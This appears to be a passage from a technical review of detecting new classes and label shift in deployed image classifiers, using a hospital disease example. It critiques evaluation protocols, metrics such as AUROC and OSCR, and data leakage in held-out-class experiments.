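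Komorniczak tested OWADD on artificial data with 50 features. It was competitive with six other drift detectors. In the novelty test, with nine new classes that were well separated from the others, the fixed copy flagged 95% of new-class inputs and accepted 85% of known ones. With poorly separated classes, it flagged only 41% of new-class inputs but still accepted 83% of known ones. On the average of the two rates over all settings, it statistically tied for best with an older method, ECSMiner.

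The known classes never drifted in the novelty test, so the experiment doesn't show whether OWADD can tell a new class from a known class whose appearance has changed. It would probably do this poorly, because a copy that never updates will have large errors on both.

### LargeMonitor: asking a model for the cause

*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses large pretrained models to detect a change and then explain it. A vision model with fixed weights converts each batch of images into features, which the system compares with features from recent images. A lasting drop in similarity raises an alarm. The system then selects the images that differ most from the recent ones and prompts a multimodal model, which handles both images and text, to name the cause.

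| Named cause | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| New class | Add a small trainable module and freeze the existing ones |
| Domain shift, such as photographs giving way to drawings | Adapt the features slightly, or replay more examples from the new domain |
| Corrupted data | Skip the batch, clean it or learn from it more slowly |
| Noise or a false alarm | Do nothing |

The list has no entry for a pure change in proportions. If B became more common, all the diseases would still be familiar, and the multimodal model might well report that the alarm was false. The hospital would then do nothing when it should reweight the scores. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues can identify a change in proportions but not a new class, so a hospital could reasonably use both.

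Yuan and colleagues tested the responses on a sequence of ten tasks they built, which alternated between new classes, style changes and corruptions. Adding LargeMonitor to an existing learning method raised average accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1% and final accuracy from 82.1% to 82.2%. They conclude that choosing the response by cause substantially outperforms a fixed response.

The evidence for that is weak. Yuan and colleagues define diagnosis accuracy as the share of detected changes for which the multimodal model names the right cause, but they report no figure for it, only an example of a correct answer. They also call the version that adapts to the cause "oracle", which usually means the system was given the true answers. If so, the gain is what a perfect diagnosis would achieve, and the multimodal model's own diagnoses might achieve less.

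Part of the gain may also come from the alarm alone. In a separate experiment, the system signalled changes to the learning method without identifying their cause. Average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.1% to 51.9% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. These gains are at least as large as the one on the sequence of mixed changes.

The learning method also receives true labels throughout, so it can learn a new class as soon as examples arrive. A hospital still waiting for diagnoses could use LargeMonitor's alarm and explanation, but not its response to a new class, because that response needs the diagnoses as labels.

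### Retraining on a schedule

A hospital might avoid this choice by retraining the classifier every month. New data would reflect the new proportions and include the new disease, whatever the cause of the change. This argument is strong when diagnoses are prompt and complete, and earlier results from Toronto and elsewhere support it.

Retraining on the model's own labels can't add a class. Suppose the hospital collects 10,000 patient images (40% A, 40% B and 20% C) and the earlier classifier labels them. It labels 6,300 images as A, including 1,900 that show C. No image is labelled C, so the retrained model can't learn a third output. Instead, it learns to classify C as A. A novelty score based on the new training data will then rate C as familiar, so the monthly update also makes the disease harder to detect.

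Further rounds don't help, and they may make the model stop predicting some classes. Amar and Lindenbaum found that a model learning from its own predictions gradually used fewer classes even when the images were balanced.

A pipeline can propose a new class without labels by grouping the images it has rejected. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method, OWT3, that creates new reference points for images unlike any known class. But the group might be a disease, a subtype of B or the output of a faulty scanner, so someone still has to find out which it is.

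Even retraining on doctors' labels can miss C. If the form that doctors fill in offers only A and B, the new training data will contain no other label. C may also be too rare to turn up often in a random sample. If it affects 1% of patients and doctors label 500 random images a month, only about five will show C. If the doctors instead label 500 images flagged by a novelty score that flags 80% of C images and 5% of all others, about 14% of them, or 70 images, will show C.

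The hospital needs randomly selected images as well as flagged ones. Flagged images alone would misrepresent the class proportions and leave out the C images that most resemble A or B, which the novelty score misses.

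## Experiments that leave classes out of training

Researchers can't test a monitoring system on a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so they use held-out-class experiments. They remove a known class from the training data and include it in the deployment data as the unseen class. Because they know the true label of every image, they can score the system's output exactly. Whether the scores would apply to a real new disease depends on how they choose the class and what else they vary.

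### The protocol

Take a collection of handwritten digits, which has ten classes.

1. Choose the classes to omit, preferably at random. Suppose they are 2, 3, 5 and 8.
2. Remove every image of those classes from the training data, and also from the data for tuning thresholds and other settings.
3. Train the classifier and any novelty detector on the six remaining classes.
4. Build the deployment data from fresh images of the six known classes, and mix in the omitted classes at a chosen share. A 1% share of 10,000 images means 9,900 known images and 100 unseen ones.
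5. Run the system on this mixture without labels, then use the labels to score its output.
6. Repeat with other choices of omitted classes.

There are 210 ways to leave out four of the ten digits, and the choice can greatly affect the results. *Class Anchor Clustering* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual five random splits per dataset. When Chaudhari and colleagues tested a domain discriminator on scene photographs, its AUPRC averaged 0.54 over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22. With that much variation, an average over five runs has a standard error of about 0.10. Two methods tested on different splits could easily differ by that much by chance, so researchers should compare methods on the same splits.

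Dhifli and Diallo (2016), in *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, propose leave-P-class-out cross-validation. They pick P classes at random and divide the images of the other classes into five parts. They train on four parts, then test on the fifth together with all the images of the omitted classes. They repeat this for each of the five parts and for up to ten choices of omitted classes.

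This makes good use of a small collection, but the share of images from unseen classes becomes a side effect of how many classes are omitted. Their collection has about 180 images of each digit, so omitting one digit puts 180 images of an unseen digit alongside about 323 images of known digits, an unseen share of 36%. Omitting four digits raises the share to 77%. A hospital preparing for a rare disease would need to set the share deliberately, as Chaudhari and colleagues do by adjusting the number of images from the new class.

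What an experiment tests also depends on which dataset loses the class. If researchers omit B from training, it becomes an unseen class. In a knock-out test, like the one by Rabanser and colleagues, they remove B from the deployment data instead, which changes only the proportions of known classes. A knock-out result is therefore no evidence about detecting new diseases.

### Openness

Papers often describe how hard such an experiment is by its "openness", which has two definitions. Dhifli and Diallo divide the number of unseen classes by the number of all classes, so six known and four unseen digits give 4/10 = 0.40. The more common formula is

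openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (classes to recognise + classes in the test data)]

For the same digits, this gives 1 − √[12 / (6 + 10)] = 0.134. Geng and colleagues point out that the formula can give a negative value. If a classifier trains on ten classes but only has to recognise three of them, and the test data contain 15, the result is 1 − √(20/18) = −0.05. They replace the number of classes to recognise with the number of training classes, which gives 0.106. The two versions give the same result when the classifier has to recognise every class it trained on.

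All these formulas only count classes, so an experiment with diseases A, B and C has the same openness whether C makes up 1% of patients or half of them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the visual similarity of known and unseen classes also affects difficulty, and results in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) suggest that this similarity can matter more than openness. Wang and colleagues tested a simple novelty score, based on the highest softmax score, on four standard benchmarks.

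| Benchmark | Known classes | Unseen classes | Openness (square-root formula) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.134 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 0.333 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 0.629 | 0.902 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.574 | 0.798 |

CIFAR+10 was easier than CIFAR-10 although its openness is more than twice as high. The known classes in CIFAR+10 are all non-animals and the unseen classes are all animals. TinyImageNet was much harder than CIFAR+50 although its openness is lower, probably because many of its classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog.

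### What to measure

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unseen image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. It needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the unseen share, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but it doesn't show how a score would perform in a hospital. Suppose the scores of known and unseen images follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.90. A threshold that flags 5% of known images then catches 57% of unseen ones, and a threshold that flags 1% catches only 30%. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, as in these examples, is more useful for planning, and researchers can set the threshold using known images alone.

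Chaudhari and colleagues use "false positive" to mean an image from a known class flagged as new, whereas Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, use it to mean an image from an unseen class accepted as known.

Neither AUROC nor recall checks whether known images get the right label. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) does. At each threshold on the classifier's confidence, it compares two quantities:

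correct classification rate = known images with the right label and confidence at or above the threshold / all known images

acceptance rate = unseen images with confidence at or above the threshold / all unseen images

Plotting the share of known images that are accepted and correctly labelled against the share of unseen images that are accepted gives a curve. If the hospital's classifier accepts and correctly labels 700 of 1,000 known images and accepts 10 of 100 unseen ones, the curve has a point at 70% for known images and 10% for unseen images.

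Bisgin and colleagues show that a method with a higher AUROC can correctly classify fewer known images when very few unseen ones may be accepted. In one experiment, the known classes were dog breeds and the unseen classes included vehicles and food. A score based on the network's raw outputs had the highest AUROC, 0.979. OpenMax, which used the same trained network but measures how far an image lies from typical examples of each class, had 0.954. With thresholds that accepted one unseen image in a thousand, however, OpenMax correctly classified 36% of known images and the raw score only 21%.

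They also object to summarising the OSCR curve by the area under it, because some curves stop before reaching low acceptance rates. If many unseen images get a confidence of exactly 1, no threshold can exclude them without excluding everything. When the known and unseen classes were similar, 10 of the 15 combinations of training and scoring methods could not reach an acceptance rate of one in a thousand. Reporting the correct classification rate at a few fixed acceptance rates is better.

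A pipeline that corrects class proportions also needs an estimate of the share of cases from unseen classes, so the error in that estimate is worth measuring. A small error can be misleading when the share itself is small. If the unseen class C makes up 1% of patients, a method that always estimates zero is off by only one percentage point. Researchers should include this method as a baseline.

The last measure is delay to alarm, the number of images that arrive between the first C patient and the alarm. It means little without a false-alarm rate, since a system that raises an alarm every day has almost no delay. Li and Shelhamer built a stream suitable for measuring delay, with up to three batches of only unseen images between batches of known ones, but they were studying adaptation and measured accuracy and ranking quality instead.

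### How large the window must be

If a share s of images comes from unseen classes, the chance that a window of n images contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With a share of 1% and 100 images, the chance is 63%, so more than a third of windows contain none. A 95% chance requires about 300 images, or about 3,000 if the share is 0.1%.

However, one C image is rarely enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose a novelty score flags 5% of images from known classes and 80% of C images. In a window of 100 images, it flags five on average when C is absent and 5.75 when C makes up 1%. This difference is small compared with the ordinary variation between windows, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs about 5,500 images to detect it 80% of the time.

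When half the deployment images come from unseen classes, as in many open-set adaptation experiments, the same score flags about 43 images out of 100, and almost any test will succeed. Chaudhari and colleagues say that existing benchmarks focus on large new classes, and they recommend smaller ones, which they consider more realistic.

### A two-by-two design

Even with 5,500 images, a change in the proportions of A and B can also cause a rise in flags. Suppose the 5% false-alarm rate is an average of 2% for A images and 8% for B images. If B rises from half to three-quarters of patients, the flag rate becomes 6.5%, which is higher than the 5.75% produced by the arrival of C at 1%. An experiment that adds C but never changes the relative proportions of A and B can't reveal this problem.

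Researchers can reveal it by varying the two changes separately. In the table, the training images are half A and half B.

| | Unseen class absent | Unseen class present |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions fixed | 50% A, 50% B. Correct output: no change | 45% A, 45% B, 10% C. Correct output: a new class at 10%, with A and B still equally common |
| Proportions changed | 25% A, 75% B. Correct output: B is more common, and the unseen share is zero | 22.5% A, 67.5% B, 10% C. Correct output: a new class at 10%, with B three times as common as A |

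The cell with changed proportions and no unseen class measures false novelty alarms. Any new class reported there is an error, as is the entire estimated unseen share. Some false alarms occur even when nothing changes, so the false alarm rate should be compared with the rate in the unchanged cell. If a system reports a new class in 5% of unchanged windows but in 40% of windows where only the proportions changed, it is mistaking label shift for novelty. The cell with fixed proportions and C present can reveal the opposite mistake, where the system reports the presence of C as an increase in A or B.

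If a novelty score stays fixed after training, researchers could fill in the missing cells without new runs by publishing the false-alarm rate for each known class. Readers could then calculate the expected number of flags for any mix of A and B, as above. Methods that learn from the deployment data, such as PULSE, CoLOR and test-time adaptation, need a separate run for each cell because their scores depend on the mix they receive.

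### Which cells published experiments fill

| Experiment | Fixed, absent | Changed, absent | Fixed, present | Changed, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, knock-out test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CALD, changed proportions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Miller and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| OWADD, novelty test | No | No | Yes | No |
| Li and Shelhamer | Accuracy only | No | Yes | No |
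| PULSE, main experiments | No | No | No | Yes |
| CoLOR, main experiments | No | No | Yes | Partly |

None of these experiments fills all four cells. Two change the class proportions but never add a new class, and the five that include a new class leave the false-novelty cell empty. A hospital choosing among these methods could learn how well some detect C, or how others respond to a rise in B, but not both for the same method.

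CoLOR's last cell is marked "partly" because the experiments mainly changed what the known classes looked like. The PU method uPU detected the new class with an AUPRC of 1.00 without background shift, but only 0.21 with it. If Chaudhari and colleagues had tested only stable known classes, uPU would have looked like one of the best methods available.

Li and Shelhamer ran their methods without any unseen class, but they reported only how accurately the methods labelled the known images. Reporting the share of images that each method wrongly rejected would have helped to fill the false-novelty cell, but they would also have needed to vary the proportions of the known classes.

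### Easy and distant classes

A new disease may look very much like a known one, whereas a class omitted at random may look like nothing in the training data. Bisgin and colleagues tested both situations on ImageNet photographs. When the known classes were dogs and the unseen ones were objects, replacing softmax scores with raw scores raised the correct classification rate from 55% to 66%, at an acceptance rate of 10%. When the unseen classes resembled the known ones, the same replacement lowered the rate from 54% to 52%, and the researchers concluded that no method they tested gave a reasonable improvement over a simple softmax threshold. Testing only with classes that are easy to tell apart can therefore make a new method look worthwhile when it would add nothing for a new lung infection that resembles known ones.

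Unseen classes that differ more from the known ones aren't always easier to detect when a model adapts during use, though. Li and Shelhamer used corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs as known images, and either house numbers or CIFAR-100 photographs as unseen ones. UniEnt separated the house numbers better, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.82 for the CIFAR-100 photographs. Tent separated the more similar CIFAR-100 photographs better, with 0.77 against 0.70. The house numbers also lowered Tent's accuracy on known images more than the CIFAR-100 photographs did, so they may have disrupted its updates.

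An omitted class can be so similar to the known ones that novelty scores tend to be lower for its images than for images of known classes. *Testing the Test* (2026) explains that most scores are high for images that lie far from the training data or in sparse regions. If the omitted class lies where known images are densely packed, many of its images score low, while unusual images of known classes score high. The AUROC therefore depends heavily on which class the researchers omitted, and for some classes it can fall below 0.5. The paper calls such experiments ill-posed and proposes measuring the overlap between the omitted and known classes before running them.

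That is good advice for comparing methods, but a hospital shouldn't discard these cases, because it would most like to know in advance about a disease that is hard to tell apart from the known ones. Publishing results for each omitted class, as well as the average, would serve both purposes.

### Unseen classes from another dataset

Many experiments take the unseen class from a different collection, which also changes the camera, the resolution and the typical background. A detector can then succeed by recognising the style of the images. The equivalent mistake in a hospital would be to take all the C images from another site with a different scanner.

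Wang and colleagues give some indication of how much this helps. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the simple softmax score had an average AUROC of 0.934 on six other collections, compared with 0.889 on the four benchmarks in the openness table. Most of that gap comes from TinyImageNet, without which the second average is 0.919, and two of the three remaining benchmarks use unseen classes from CIFAR-100. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about style.

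One proposal is to test new classes and changes in appearance separately, using new ImageNet categories for the first and altered photographs of familiar categories for the second. Ordinary image processing can also create a difference in style, leaving artefacts that make detection trivially easy, so *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a special resizing procedure.

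A hospital could add a control group of patients with A or B whose images came from the second scanner. If the novelty score flags them as often as it flags C, the score is responding to the scanner.

### Omitted classes that leak into training or tuning

Researchers can easily break the second step of the protocol, because they need some unfamiliar images to tune a detector and the omitted classes are readily available. Bisgin and colleagues measured how much this can matter by splitting the classes into known classes, "negative" classes that the network could use in training and tuning, and unseen classes that appeared only in the final test. In one experiment, the known and negative classes were all dogs and the unseen classes were other four-legged animals.

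| Training | AUROC, negative classes | AUROC, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 0.702 | 0.773 |
| Known and negative classes | 0.918 | 0.818 |

The negative dogs were naturally harder to detect than the other animals. Training on them improved detection by 0.216 for new photographs of the same kinds of dog, but by only 0.045 for unseen classes. Reporting the first figure as the gain on unseen classes would overstate that gain almost fivefold.

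Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with Outlier Exposure, a method that trains on a large collection of unrelated images. It was almost perfect on small benchmarks but performed poorly on larger ones. They attribute much of its success to overlap between those training images and the test images.

The choice of threshold can also make a method look better than it is. Li and Shelhamer compared each method's own filter with the single threshold on prediction entropy that maximised the average of accuracy on known classes and rejection rate on unseen ones. That threshold raised the average from 52% to 67% for OSTTA and from 73% to 77% for UniEnt. Tuning on other types of corruption selected the same thresholds, which suggests that a threshold may still work after a change of camera or weather. It doesn't show that the threshold would suit a different unseen class.

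A leak can also make detection look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a novelty detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unseen class, and got an AUROC of 0.326 because the memos had been left in the training data. The detector treated them as familiar, which was correct but counted as an error. After removing the memos and retraining, Balachandran got an AUROC of 0.911.

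To find such mistakes without retraining, Balachandran suggests checking whether a model given the true labels separates the supposedly unseen class almost perfectly while no detector working without those labels reaches an AUROC of 0.65. In a controlled test on photographs, this check found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairings, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considers hard rather than contaminated. This kind of leak therefore seems more likely in an experiment that a hospital builds from its own archive than in a standard pairing.

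The test images can be contaminated too. Balachandran describes a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues which found that, in some widely used collections of "unseen" images for ImageNet, more than half the images contained objects from known classes.

### Pretrained models that have already met the class

Most image classifiers now start from a model pretrained on a very large image collection. Removing C from the hospital's own training data doesn't remove it from that collection. Chaudhari and colleagues used scene photographs partly because the scene categories aren't among ImageNet's labels, so a network pretrained on ImageNet had not learned them as classes. They also used CLIP but couldn't make the same check, because its training data aren't public. Those data almost certainly include mountains and hills, which were among the "unseen" classes.

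Evidence on individual images suggests that earlier exposure can raise accuracy. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that a pretrained model was about 14 percentage points more accurate on benchmark images that had leaked into its pretraining data than on images that had not. Some of that gap might arise because widely copied images are also easier. The study concerns repeated images, not repeated classes, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining inflates novelty detection results.

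Some researchers go further and question whether "unseen class" is still a meaningful term. *OODBench* (2026) argues that models trained on images and text together no longer fit the traditional assumption of a closed list of training categories with new categories outside it. If a model has already been trained on nearly everything, detecting new classes may seem an obsolete problem.

This objection is largely right about everyday photographs. If an experiment omits "bicycle" from a small training set but uses a model pretrained on the web, it tests whether the system can recognise that bicycles aren't on its list of classes, rather than whether it can detect a class it has never been trained on. Recognising that bicycles aren't on the list is easier when the model already has a good representation of them. In the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, ZOC, a CLIP-based method that uses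 neither the training data nor the deployment data, came close to perfect on CIFAR-100.

But familiarity hasn't made detection reliable. On the scene photographs, ZOC's AUROC was only 0.82 and its AUPRC about 0.2. Background shift hardly affected ZOC, an advantage over methods that train on the old data. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that conventional benchmarks are saturated. On three harder benchmarks, they found that recent CLIP-based detectors all struggled to some degree and that none was consistently best.

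Pretrained models also fail to recognise many unusual concepts. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 CLIP-type models, released from 2021 to 2025, on 30,752 images of such concepts. A model was counted as recognising a concept if the image matched the concept's description more closely than a threshold that about 5% of ordinary images would exceed for any description on the list. The best model recognised 79.8% of the images, and 59.6% of a harder subset. On the full set, models released in 2025 averaged 72.5%, slightly below the 74.6% average for models released in 2024.

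These figures probably understate how well the models can recognise the classes. Luo and colleagues chose the harder subset by keeping images that an early CLIP model matched poorly to their descriptions, a method that would also keep wrongly described images. They relied partly on web searches and did not check every description by hand. The results measure recognition, not whether a model flags unfamiliar classes, and don't cover larger multimodal models or anything released in 2026. They are good evidence that wide pretraining leaves gaps, but not of how large those gaps are today.

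A more basic reply to the objection is that a classifier with outputs only for A and B can't output C, whatever data its pretrained part was trained on. The hospital also can't learn from pretraining how common A and B are this month. Replacing the classifier with a multimodal model that can name any disease would remove the fixed list, but the hospital would then have to test whether the model identifies C correctly when C is rare and resembles A.

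To check that a class is truly unseen, researchers can search a public pretraining collection for it. Chaudhari and colleagues mention LAION, a large public collection of images and captions, but expect the search to take significant effort. Researchers can also use classes that first appeared after pretraining ended. Dated malware collections suit this because new families appear every year. For medical images, COVID-19 would be a fair test of a model pretrained in 2019, but not of one pretrained in 2026.
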